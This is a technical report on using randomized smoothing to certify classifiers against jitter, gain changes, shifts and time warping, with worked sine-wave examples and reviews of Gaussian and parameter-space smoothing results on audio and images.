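# Certifying classifiers against time warping, scaling and jitter with randomized smoothing

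## Why a norm is a poor measure of warping, and how ordinary smoothing works

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable against changes to its input. A classifier is a function that sorts inputs, such as images or recordings, into a fixed set of classes, and today it is usually a neural network. The method runs this network, called the base classifier, on many randomly changed copies of an input and predicts the class that comes up most often. The whole voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier. From the winning class's share of the vote, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction.

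Ordinary randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the input and guarantees that the prediction stays the same within some Euclidean distance. This guarantee suits small errors scattered over the coordinates, but it is poorly suited to many of the changes that signals undergo in use, such as when someone turns up the gain of a microphone, a recording starts a little late, or a motor runs slightly fast. The signal stays recognisable, but its stored values may move further than any distance the method can certify. A newer family of methods therefore randomizes the parameters of the transformation, such as the gain or the speed.

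### Time series and how they change

A time series is an ordered list of T measurements, x = (x(1), …, x(T)). Each x(t) is a single number here, though with several sensors it would be a vector. *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Time Series Classification* (Iwana and Uchida, 2020) collects the random changes that practitioners apply to training data and gives formulas for jitter, scaling and time warping. Shifts and speed changes are special cases of the warping formula.

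| Change | Formula | What fixes its size |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | x′(t) = x(t) + ε(t) | the standard deviation of the independent noise values ε(t) |
| Scaling | x′(t) = a · x(t), with a > 0 | the gain a |
| Shift | x′(t) = x(t − s) | the delay s |
| Speed change | x′(t) = x(c · t), with c > 0 | the speed factor c |
| Time warp | x′(t) = x(τ(t)), with τ increasing | the whole function τ |

Two of these names have other meanings elsewhere. Engineers also use "jitter" for errors in the sampling times, which this report calls timing jitter. Scaling a series changes only its amplitude, unlike scaling an image, which changes its size. Iwana and Uchida mention drawing the gain from a Gaussian with mean 1, which occasionally produces a negative gain and turns the signal upside down. The formula in another survey, *Data Augmentation techniques in time series domain* (2022), requires a positive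 gain, and so does the table.

A general warp can't be described by a single number, as a gain or a delay can, because it makes some moments of the signal arrive early and others late. One common method bends the time axis along a smooth curve through a few random knots. Another, window warping, picks a stretch of the series at random and plays it at double or half speed. Even a plain speed change requires interpolation, because the rescaled time c · t usually falls between two stored samples.

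Whether a change preserves the class depends on the task. Iwana and Uchida note that jitter is a natural assumption for sensor or audio data but an odd one for series that trace the outline of an object in a picture. Speeding up a recording by 10% leaves a spoken word the same but might move a heartbeat across a diagnostic threshold. A certificate against speed changes is therefore useful only where the prediction should stay the same.

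### Adversarial changes, norms and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier returns a different class. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) defines x′ as an adversarial example of x if the classifier returns different classes for the two and DIST(x, x′) ≤ δ. The definition leaves DIST open, and the choice of DIST determines which alterations count as slight.

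The usual choice is an l_p norm of the difference,

‖x − x′‖_p = (Σ |x(t) − x′(t)|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance, and as p grows towards infinity it approaches the largest single difference. An l_p ball of radius r around x contains every series within that distance of x. A certificate is a proof that the classifier returns the same class throughout such a ball, and the certified radius is the largest r for which the proof holds. Adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked inputs, provides no such proof, so the network may withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one.

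All l_p norms compare x(t) with x′(t) at the same t. If a peak moves two samples to the right, the sum counts an error both where the peak was and where it now is. The opening figure of *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) shows two heartbeat recordings that look alike to a human reader but are far apart in l_1. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a series whose l_p distance from the original rises from 0.2 to 1.4 after a small shift or rescaling. The paper instead uses the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which is the smallest pointwise distance over all allowed alignments of the time steps.

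In experiments on real series, Belkhouja and colleagues found adversarial examples that were further from the original in l_2 distance than series of two different classes are from each other. A ball large enough to include the harmless warps can therefore also include signals that belong to another class.

A small example makes the sizes concrete. Take a sine wave of amplitude 1 with 4 cycles in 128 samples, so that one cycle lasts 32 samples. The squares of its values sum to 64, and its l_2 norm is 8. A 10% increase in gain adds a tenth of the series to itself and moves it by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. A delay of one sample turns the phase by 2π/32, and the distance is 8 × 2 sin(π/32), or about 1.57. (The sine continues beyond the window here, so nothing falls off the edge.)

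A 10% speed-up that starts in step with the original moves the series by about 10.02 in l_2 norm. The distance is this large because the timing difference accumulates: after t samples, the faster sine is 0.1 · t samples ahead. By the end of the window it is ahead by almost 13 samples, or 0.4 of a cycle, so its peaks nearly line up with the original's troughs. Replacing the whole series with zeros would move it by only 8, which is less than the slight speed-up does.

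Anchoring the speed-up at the middle of the window reduces the distance to about 5.9, because the two series then match at the centre and drift apart towards both ends. Changing p does not help. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest single difference, which is 1.86 between the original and the start-anchored speed-up but 1 between the original and the series of zeros.

### The vote and its radius

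Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. For a base classifier f and noise level σ, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate, that is, jitter. Suppose that f returns class A with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

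R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Almost everyone sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which is always safe, so the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes starts from the fact that moving the input x by δ moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ. We know only that f returns A on a region containing at least a share p_A of the original cloud. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics, the region with that share that loses the most when the cloud moves is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, this region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the cloud, which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Any other classifier with the same p_A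 does at least as well. The argument doesn't depend on the architecture of f, so the method works for networks far too large for other kinds of proof.

For the sine, let σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.2816 = 0.64.

| Change to the sine | l_2 distance | Multiple of the radius 0.64 | Change that uses up the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more gain | 0.80 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Shift by one sample | 1.57 | 2.4 | 0.41 of a sample |
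| Replacement by zeros | 8.00 | 12.5 | – |
| 10% faster, anchored at the start | 10.02 | 15.6 | 0.56% |

So the certificate covers a gain change of up to 8%, which might satisfy some users, and a speed change of about half a percent, which would satisfy few. Beyond the radius, p_A alone no longer rules out a change in the prediction. For the 10% gain change, the worst-case share of the vote falls to Φ(1.28 − 1.6), about 37%, although a real network may well classify the louder sine correctly.

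Noise with standard deviation 0.5 on 128 samples has a length of about 0.5 × √128 ≈ 5.7, nearly nine times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues remark on the same gap for images and suggest that the large random change masks the small deliberate one. The gap arises because the noise spreads over 128 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 along any one of them, while an attacker can concentrate the whole change in one direction.

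### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification routine of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling. The routine first draws a small batch of noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and guesses the winning class from them. It then draws n fresh copies and counts how many the base classifier assigns to that class. The second batch is fresh because reusing the draws that selected the class could inflate the estimate. From the count, the routine computes a one-sided lower confidence bound, which it uses as p_A in the radius formula. If the bound is above one half, it returns the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A); otherwise it abstains. With probability at least 1 − α over the draws, where α is usually 0.001, the routine either abstains or returns a radius that holds.

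The bound normally comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval for a binomial proportion, which gives the smallest p for which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability above α. When n is large, the bound is only slightly below the observed share of votes. To reach p_A = 0.9, as in the sine example, the winning class needs about 930 votes out of 1,000, or about 90,300 out of 100,000.

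Near certainty the picture changes. If all n copies receive the same class, the bound is α^(1/n), and no outcome gives a higher one.

| Samples n | Highest possible p_A (α = 0.001) | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Taking a hundred times as many samples raises the ceiling on the certified radius by just over half. (Cohen and colleagues give a rounded figure of roughly 100,000 samples for a radius of 4σ, but their formula requires about 218,000.) Even a base classifier that never errs under noise hits this ceiling, so published curves of certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius, fall abruptly to zero at their right-hand end.

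Readers can easily mistake this ceiling for a property of the network. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, smoothed the waveforms of spoken keywords and of environmental sounds with n = 10,000. They report the same median radii for both datasets, rising from 0.007996 at σ = 0.0025 to 0.063972 at σ = 0.02. Each of these is 3.20σ, which means that all 10,000 noisy copies of the median clip agreed and the radius reflects the number of copies drawn. These radii are also small compared with the signal. A one-second clip with 16,000 samples and unit average power has a norm of about 126, so a gain error of about 0.05% arising after normalisation would use up the largest radius.

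Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary, especially near p_A = 1, and that adding a random draw to its definition gives the best possible interval. The gain is small. At n = 1,000 with a unanimous vote, the median draw raises the largest certifiable radius from 2.46σ to about 2.50σ. Voráček's other proposal saves more work. It tests whether an input is robust at one given radius, using a running confidence bound to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. When the input clearly can't be certified at that radius, this may take perhaps ten samples instead of 100,000.

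Certification takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds and 100,000 samples to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large benchmark for image classifiers. Certifying the 50,000 images that *RRISE* (2026) takes as its reference requires more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a radius is much faster, at 0.15 seconds per image with 100 samples, but with so few samples the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

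### Why more noise does not rescue the norm

The radius is proportional to σ, so a larger radius requires more noise. Speeding up the sine by 10% moves it a distance of 10.02. Certifying that distance with 100,000 samples and a unanimous vote would require a σ of at least 2.63, more than two and a half times the amplitude of the wave. The base classifier would have to recognise the signal under that noise practically every time.

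Developers normally train the base classifier on noisy copies with the same σ. Without this step, certified accuracy drops sharply, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows on two image datasets. Even with this training, more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack. At radius 3 with σ = 1, they certified 12%, and accuracy without an attack was 44%. There is less evidence for time series. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) judged that plain Gaussian smoothing performed modestly and gave little assurance on datasets where networks were already fragile.

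No classifier, smoothed or not, can have a certified l_2 radius above 8 at both the sine and another series of norm 8 that belongs to a different class. Both balls would contain the series of zeros, so the classifier would have to return two classes for it. A ball wide enough for the 10% speed-up is therefore impossible for at least one of the two signals, and a better network or more samples would not change this.

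Images show the same mismatch. In their slides *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, Li, Weber and colleagues calculate that a 10% increase in brightness adds 0.1 to each of about 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet picture, which gives an l_2 distance of about 38.7. The largest radius in the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues is 3. Networks do fail on such changes. In the accompanying paper, *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report that random brightness shifts within ±40% cut the accuracy of a strong ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

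A sharper theorem about the same noise would not close the gap, because Cohen and colleagues also proved that theirs is exact. For every δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed version changes its prediction at x + δ. Given only the vote shares, the set of changes that Gaussian noise can certify is therefore an l_2 ball. Speeding up a sine traces a single curve through the space of series, and a ball that reaches far along this curve must reach equally far in every other direction. To certify changes along the curve specifically, the random changes used for smoothing must also follow it.

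## Certificates from noise in the transformation parameters

A developer can protect a classifier against delays by running it on randomly shifted copies of a recording, instead of noisy ones, and taking the most common prediction. Because only the delay varies, the certified radius is in samples or milliseconds. The same method works for gain, speed and other changes that a few numbers can describe.

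Write ψ(x, α) for the input x after a transformation with parameter α. The parameter-smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(ψ(x, β)) = c), where β follows the smoothing distribution.

Ordinary smoothing is the special case where β is a list of T independent Gaussian values and ψ(x, β) = x + β. For other transformations, the sampling routine of Cohen and colleagues changes only in how it makes the random copies.

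Two groups published this generalisation at about the same time. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proved it for Gaussian smoothing distributions and transformations whose parameters add when composed. The group's preprint, *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), already included volume changes in audio. *TSS* (Li and colleagues, circulated in 2020, final version 2021) allowed any smoothing distribution with a density and introduced resolvable transformations, which its proof relies on.

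### Resolvable transformations

A signal x may change before it reaches the smoothed classifier. The literature calls the cause of this change the attacker, even when it is only a turned knob or a late trigger. The attacker picks a parameter α and turns x into ψ(x, α). The defender doesn't know α and applies a second transformation with a random parameter β, so the base classifier receives ψ(ψ(x, α), β).

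A transformation is resolvable if a single application, with a suitable parameter, always has the same effect as these two:

ψ(ψ(x, α), β) = ψ(x, γ_α(β)) for every x, α and β.

The resolving function γ_α gives the combined parameter and must not depend on x. Li and colleagues also require it to be one-to-one and smooth, so that the combined parameter has a probability density whenever β does. If γ_α(β) = α + β, they call the transformation additive, while Fischer and colleagues call it composable. The examples below assume a continuous-time signal with no edges.

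| Transformation | Parameter | Combined parameter | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter, x + ε | the noise values ε | ε₁ + ε₂ | yes |
| Shift | delay s | s₁ + s₂ | yes |
| Gain e^k | logarithm k of the gain | k₁ + k₂ | yes |
| Speed factor e^u | logarithm u of the factor | u₁ + u₂ | yes |
| Gaussian blur | variance v of the blurring curve, v ≥ 0 | v₁ + v₂ | yes |
| Offset and gain, e^k(x + b) | the pair (k, b) | (k₁ + k₂, b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂) | no |

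Gains and speed factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The transformation in the last row is resolvable but not additive, because the attacker's gain rescales the defender's offset. Li and colleagues treat this case for images, where the offset is brightness and the gain is contrast.

### How the proof works

Fix an input x for which the smoothed classifier returns class A. The base classifier f divides the parameter space into an A-region, where f(ψ(x, z)) = A, and the rest. Let h(z) = 1 if z is in the A-region, and h(z) = 0 otherwise.

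Without an attack, A's share of the vote is the probability that β lands in the A-region, which we know from sampling is at least p_A. After the attack, the base classifier receives ψ(x, γ_α(β)), and A's share is the probability that γ_α(β) lands in the A-region. The region depends only on f and the original x, so the attack changes only the distribution of the parameter.

Let w₀ be the density of β and w₁ the density of γ_α(β). We know that the A-region has probability at least p_A under w₀, but not where it lies. In the worst case, it lies where the attack reduces the density by the largest factor, which is where w₁/w₀ is lowest. So let S be the set of parameters at which w₁/w₀ ≤ t, with t chosen so that S has probability p_A under w₀. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the probability of the A-region under w₁ is at least that of S.

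The argument takes a few lines. A's new share minus the new probability of S is

∫ h w₁ − ∫_S w₁ = ∫_(outside S) h w₁ − ∫_S (1 − h) w₁.

Outside S the density w₁ is larger than t · w₀, and inside S it is at most t · w₀. Replacing w₁ with t · w₀ therefore cannot raise the first integral on the right or lower the second, and the difference is at least

t · (∫_(outside S) h w₀ − ∫_S (1 − h) w₀) = t · (∫ h w₀ − ∫_S w₀) ≥ t · (p_A − p_A) = 0.

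If S has a probability above one half under w₁, class A keeps its majority and g(ψ(x, α)) = g(x). The certificate consists of all α that meet this condition. Given a separate upper bound p_B for the other classes, the same argument limits their new shares, and g still returns A whenever A's lower bound exceeds their upper bound. The proof also holds if h(z) is a confidence score between 0 and 1, as in Li and colleagues' definition of their smoothed classifier.

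For some distributions the ratio w₁/w₀ is constant over a wide region, and no threshold t gives S a probability of exactly p_A. S must then include only part of that region. Li and colleagues' printed theorem omits the requirement that S have a probability of at most p_A under w₀, although their proof uses it. The omission is harmless for Gaussian noise. For exponential noise with mean 1 and p_A = 0.9, applying the printed definition literally gives a radius of 2.30, but the correct radius is 1.61, which matches their own formula for exponential noise.

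### The Gaussian radius

Take one additive parameter, a smoothing distribution N(0, σ²) and an attack α > 0. The attack moves the distribution to N(α, σ²), and the ratio of the densities is

w₁(z)/w₀(z) = exp((αz − α²/2)/σ²).

The ratio grows with z, so S contains every z up to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the one-parameter version of the half-space in ordinary smoothing. The rest of the calculation is the same as there: after the attack, S has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − α/σ), and with the mirror image for negative α the certified radius is

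R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula is the one for ordinary smoothing, but σ and R now have the unit of the parameter. With several additive parameters, each with its own independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σᵢ, the condition becomes

√(Σ (αᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which describes an ellipsoid in the space of parameters. Fischer and colleagues also cover correlated noise, which tilts the ellipsoid.

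A smoothed classifier might delay the earlier sine wave, which has 32 samples per cycle, by random amounts with σ = 8 samples. If p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 8 × 1.28, or about 10.3 samples. The worst base classifier consistent with p_A = 0.9 returns A for every delay below 10.3 samples and another class for every longer one. A gets 74% of this classifier's votes if an attacker delays the signal by 5 samples, 51% if the delay is 10 samples, and 28% if it is 15.

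Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) later derived the same radius in *General Lipschitz* by limiting how fast A's share of the vote can fall as α increases, then adding up the losses along a path from no change to the full attack. For one additive parameter with Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹(share) can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of α. It starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A) or higher, and A keeps its majority as long as it stays above zero, which gives R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

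This approach is useful mainly for combinations of resolvable transformations that have no simple formula, because a computer can estimate the limit on the slope from samples. The certificate is only as exact as that estimate. For brightness changes of up to 40% in ImageNet pictures, the two theories give the same radius, and Korzh and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69%, compared with 68% for the method of Li and colleagues.

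### Why the size of the input does not matter

The proof doesn't use the distance between x and ψ(x, α). The input only determines the A-region, and the proof assumes nothing about that region except its probability. The signal's norm and number of samples therefore don't appear in the result. Two recordings with the same p_A and the same smoothing distribution get the same radius, even if one is a hundred times longer or louder than the other.

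A delay of 10 samples moves the sine by about 13.3 in l_2 norm, further than replacing it with zeros would. With the same p_A, the earlier jitter certificate allowed a delay of 0.41 samples. The new certificate covers only delayed versions of the sine, so it does not cover the series of zeros.

Experiments on images show how much this can gain. The brightness changes of up to 40% that defeated an ordinary ImageNet classifier can move a picture by about 155 in l_2 norm. Li and colleagues smoothed over brightness and contrast and certified 70.2% of their ImageNet test images against every brightness change of that size. The smoothed classifier was right on 73.2% of the unchanged images, so certification cost only three percentage points. (They let colour values run beyond the range that a file can store, whereas a real camera would clip them.)

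The guarantee holds only for the chosen transformation. A certificate for delays of up to 10 samples does not cover an error of 0.01 in a single sample, because no delay of the signal produces that error. An attacker who can alter individual samples may still change the prediction, however large the certified delay is.

With additive parameters, a certificate computed on a transformed input can also cover the original. Suppose a deployed classifier receives x′ = ψ(x, α), without access to x, and certifies x′ up to a radius larger than |α|. Applying −α to x′ gives back x, so x lies within the certified range and the two inputs have the same class. Fischer and colleagues call this an individual guarantee because it holds for the input at hand, whereas a distributional guarantee is one that developers establish on a test set and expect to hold on average for new data. Blur has no negative parameter,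 so a certificate computed on a blurred signal covers further blurring but not the sharp original.

### When the transformation is not resolvable

Everything above depends on the attack and the defender's change combining exactly into one transformation of x. If they don't, the certificate can be completely wrong, as a four-sample example shows.

With linear interpolation, two shifts by half a sample do not equal one shift by a whole sample. Take x = (4, 0, 0, 0) and let shifts wrap around, so that a value leaving at the end comes back at the start. A half-sample shift needs values between the stored ones, and linear interpolation computes them by averaging neighbours, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0). A second half-sample shift gives (1, 2, 1, 0), whereas a single whole-sample shift of x gives (0, 4, 0, 0).

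Suppose the base classifier returns A if at most two samples are nonzero, and B otherwise. Any single shift of x spreads the 4 over at most two neighbouring positions. For example, a shift by 1.3 samples gives (0, 2.8, 1.2, 0). All random copies are therefore classified as A, and after 100,000 unanimous votes with σ = 1 sample, the routine returns a certified radius of 3.81 samples.

An attacker needs to shift x by only half a sample, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0). A further shift by a fraction u of a sample gives (2(1 − u), 2, 2u, 0), which has three non-zero values unless u is exactly zero. A random shift from a continuous distribution is a whole number of samples with probability zero, so the smoothed classifier returns B with certainty. The proof fails at the step that replaces the two changes with γ_α(β). No single shift of x has three non-zero values, so the votes on shifted copies of x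 contain no information about how the base classifier treats such a series.

The theorem is supposed to hold for every base classifier, including the contrived one in this example, and a network that reacts to sharp peaks could fail in a similar way. Fischer and colleagues encounter the same problem with rotated images and repair the certificate by bounding the interpolation error.

Even shifts by a whole number of samples don't always add up, because samples can be lost at the edges. If zeros fill the gap, shifting (1, 2, 3) right by one sample gives (0, 1, 2), and shifting back gives (1, 2, 0), without the 3. Filling the gap with a mirror image of the remaining samples also loses the 3, although Li and colleagues class image translation with such padding as additive. Whole-sample shifts that wrap around do add up exactly.

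Smoothing over a parameter may still help in practice when the theorem does not apply. Fischer and colleagues smoothed standard image classifiers, without extra training, over rotations with a standard deviation of 30°. They then rotated each test image by the worst of 100 random angles within ±30°.

| Dataset | Base classifier, unrotated images | Base classifier, rotated images | Smoothed classifier, rotated images |
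|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |

These accuracies are measured, without a proof. The test also used the same attacked images for the smoothed and base classifiers, so an attacker who chose angles to fool the smoothed classifier's vote might lower its accuracy further.

### The advantage of having few parameters

According to *GSmooth* (2022), Hayes (2020) and Yang et al. (2020) pointed out that randomized smoothing suffers from a curse of dimensionality for the l_∞ norm. Gaussian smoothing has this problem because it certifies an l_2 ball. To allow an error of up to r in every one of T samples at once, the ball needs a radius of at least r√T, which is the distance to a series in which every error equals r. A certified l_2 radius of 0.64 therefore allows an error of up to 0.057 per sample for a series of 128 samples, but only 0.005 for one of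 16,000.

More noise can sometimes make up for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that a picture with more pixels tolerates a larger σ before its content becomes unrecognisable. Similarly, a slow signal recorded at four times the rate tolerates about twice the noise, because averaging four neighbouring samples halves the noise. This offsets the doubling of √T. The gain depends on the extra samples repeating what their neighbours show, so it is smaller for a signal whose extra samples carry new detail.

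With noise in the parameters, the relevant dimension is the number of parameters, regardless of the signal's length. With one parameter, the certificate covers changes up to the full radius R. With two parameters and equal σ, the largest equal change it allows in both at once is R/√2, about 71% of the radius for either alone. The curse of dimensionality returns when there are many parameters. If a time warp is described by 100 independent knots, the certificate allows all of them to change at once by only a tenth of R each.

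Having few parameters also makes the random copies easier to classify. In high dimension, as Cohen and colleagues note, Gaussian noise puts almost no probability near the original input, so the noisy copies are unlike anything in the training data of a network trained only on clean inputs. With a single Gaussian parameter, 68% of the draws lie within one standard deviation of no change, and a delayed heartbeat still looks like a heartbeat. The rotation results fit this account, since networks without special training performed well in the vote. However, each image had only one random parameter, and the task may simply have been easy for these networks.

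A parameter with few possible values may not need smoothing. To check delays of up to 10 whole samples in either direction, a developer can run the base classifier on all 21 versions of the signal, which gives a certain result instead of one that holds with high probability. Li and colleagues mention such enumeration as an alternative for translated images. Enumeration fails for a gain or a speed factor because these vary continuously, and the base classifier's prediction could change between two tested values.

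### The base classifier still has to win the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it can't guarantee a large radius for a weak one. If the network recognises a word at normal speed but not when it is slightly faster or slower, its votes are split among classes and the routine returns a small radius or abstains. Developers therefore usually train the base classifier on randomly transformed copies of the inputs, just as they train it on noisy copies for ordinary smoothing. As in ordinary smoothing, the number of votes also limits the radius. With σ = 8 samples of delay and 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is at most about 30.5 samples.

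A low p_A is sometimes the right outcome. If the random speed changes are wide enough to turn a normal heartbeat into one that a doctor would diagnose differently, a correct base classifier must give different answers for different draws, and a high p_A would mean that the network fails to detect changes that affect the diagnosis. A network that returns the same class for every input has p_A = 1 everywhere and gets the largest radius that sampling allows, so researchers report certified accuracy and not the radius alone.

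Fischer and colleagues certified rotations on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, a subset with 10 classes. They first brought all images to the same size, so the comparison separates the difficulty of the vote from the size of the input.

| | Base classifier accuracy | Certified accuracy at 10° | Certified accuracy at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 72% | 61% |
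| ImageNet | 38% | 19% | 9% |

The paper concludes that the base classifier's robustness, not the image size, limits the method. Images of equal size gave very different results, which supports the claim about size. The evidence about robustness is less clear, because the base classifier on the full dataset was also much less accurate to begin with. These networks had to withstand pixel noise as well as rotation, because interpolation rules out the simple certificate. For both datasets, the paper checked the interpolation error only at randomly chosen attack angles.

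## Amplitude scaling and jitter, singly and together

Amplitude scaling multiplies every sample by the same positive number. It needs no interpolation and loses nothing at the edges of the recording, so scaling twice is exactly the same as scaling once by the product of the two factors. This makes scaling the easiest change to certify. Jitter, by contrast, has as many free parameters as the series has samples, and ordinary randomized smoothing already covers it.

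### Random gains

Writing the gain as e^a makes the parameter a additive. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 on a and p_A = 0.95, the certified radius is 0.3 × 1.645 = 0.49, so the certified gains run from e^(−0.49) ≈ 0.61 to e^0.49 ≈ 1.64.

At the upper end of this range, the running sine has moved by 0.64 × 8, or about 5.1, in l_2 norm. To certify that distance with the same vote share, ordinary smoothing would need jitter with a standard deviation of 3.1, about three times the amplitude of the wave. The random gains distort the sine much less. 95% of them lie between 0.56 and 1.80, and a network trained on louder and quieter copies should recognise the sine at any of these levels.

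Drawing the gain itself from a Gaussian around 1 would not work as well. An attack with gain c would multiply both the mean and the standard deviation by c, so the simple radius would no longer apply. Some sampled gains would also be negative.

### Volume changes in recorded speech

Fischer and colleagues tested gain smoothing on Speech Commands, a dataset of recordings, each up to one second long, of people saying one of 30 words. Their base classifier converted each waveform into a spectrogram and passed it to ResNet-50, a standard image network. They trained it with waveform noise of standard deviation 0.006 and random volume changes of up to 10 decibels (dB) in either direction. Decibels measure gain on a logarithmic scale, so successive changes add, and 6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude. The smoothing distribution had a standard deviation of 3 dB, and the attacker could change the volume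 by up to 3 dB in either direction, which multiplies the amplitude by a factor between 0.71 and 1.41.

Successive gains add exactly only if the recording isn't rounded between them. A sound file usually stores each sample as a 16-bit integer, so saving the attacker's louder recording introduces a small error before the defender applies the second gain. If full scale is 1, rounding 16,000 samples changes the recording by at most 0.002 in l_2 norm, and the second gain may enlarge this error. The preprint bounds the total discrepancy by 0.005, which is expected to hold for at least 95% of recordings.

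The method smooths twice to account for this discrepancy. For each of 100 random gains, an inner smoothed classifier uses 400 noisy copies, and the gain counts as a vote for a word only if the inner classifier certifies that word against errors of up to 0.005. Certifying each recording therefore required 40,000 runs of the network, and it took 138 seconds on average.

Out of 100 recordings, the base classifier was right on 94 and the smoothed classifier on 51. The quartiles of the certified radius were 0.75, 1.96 and 3.12 dB, which correspond to gains of up to 1.09, 1.25 and 1.43. (The preprint mistakenly labels these gain factors as dB.) The upper quartile of 3.12 dB exceeds the ±3 dB range for which the group estimated the rounding error, so the guarantee should stop at 3 dB. If the quartiles describe the 51 correct recordings, about 13 of the 100 had a certificate for the whole range of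 the attack.

These radii imply rather divided votes. The median of 1.96 dB is 0.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p_A of about 0.74, a low share for a network trained with volume changes of 10 dB. The inner layer is probably the cause. If its noise level equals the 0.006 used in training, certifying an error of 0.005 requires about 80% of the inner votes, and a gain that falls below that share counts as a vote against the word. Fischer and colleagues also attribute most of their lost accuracy to the error bound and the quality of the inner certificate. If so, the protection against rounding reduced accuracy far more than the protection against volume changes did.

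The experiment leaves out clipping, which does more damage than rounding. Suppose a recording peaks at 0.8 of full scale and the attacker amplifies it by 1.5. The peak should reach 1.2, but the file can't store values above 1. When the defender turns the volume down by the same factor, the peak returns to 0.67 instead of 0.8. Changing the gain alone can't flatten peaks this way, so the proof doesn't cover the clipped recording. Clipping even one sample by more than 0.005 exceeds the error bound. For this recording, the guarantee for louder versions ends at a gain of 1.25, however large the certified radius is.

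Clipping after the defender's random change does not invalidate the proof, because it then counts as the first step of the base classifier, but it can reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues scaled every waveform to an average power of 1, added noise with σ = 0.0025, and then clipped the result to ±1. Because of the scaling, many peaks lay far outside that range. Clipping reduced the share of recordings correctly classified with a positive radius from 92.25% to 80.05% for spoken keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. On the spoken keywords, clipping moved the waveform about 272 times as far as the noise did, so the loss of accuracy came mostly from distorting the speech itself.

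### Dividing by the norm instead

Smoothing over the gain is unnecessary where amplitude is irrelevant to the class, because the classifier can normalise its input instead. The series x/‖x‖₂ is the same for x and for every positive multiple of x, so a classifier that first divides its input by its norm returns the same class with certainty at every positive gain. Many audio systems already normalise their input in a similar way.

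Bounded robustness is preferable when amplitude carries information. A worn bearing may produce a vibration signal with the same shape as a healthy one's but a larger amplitude, and dividing by the norm would then make the two signals identical. A classifier smoothed over gains can keep its prediction when a sensor reads 20% too high and still change it when the amplitude rises tenfold. Log-gain smoothing leaves the shape x/‖x‖₂ unchanged and adds Gaussian noise to log ‖x‖₂, so the base classifier can use the strength of the signal, but only coarsely.

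The certified ranges of two classes still can't overlap. If the faulty vibration is exactly twice as strong as the healthy one, the two log-gain radii can sum to at most ln 2, so if the radii are equal, each signal can be certified for gains up to 1.41. Both signals can be certified for gains from 0.61 to 1.64 only if one is at least 2.7 times as strong as the other.

Normalisation also amplifies the background hiss of a nearly silent recording to full strength, and a single loud click changes the scale of everything around it. Smoothing over the gain avoids both problems because the random gains don't depend on the recording.

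### Jitter and the length of the series

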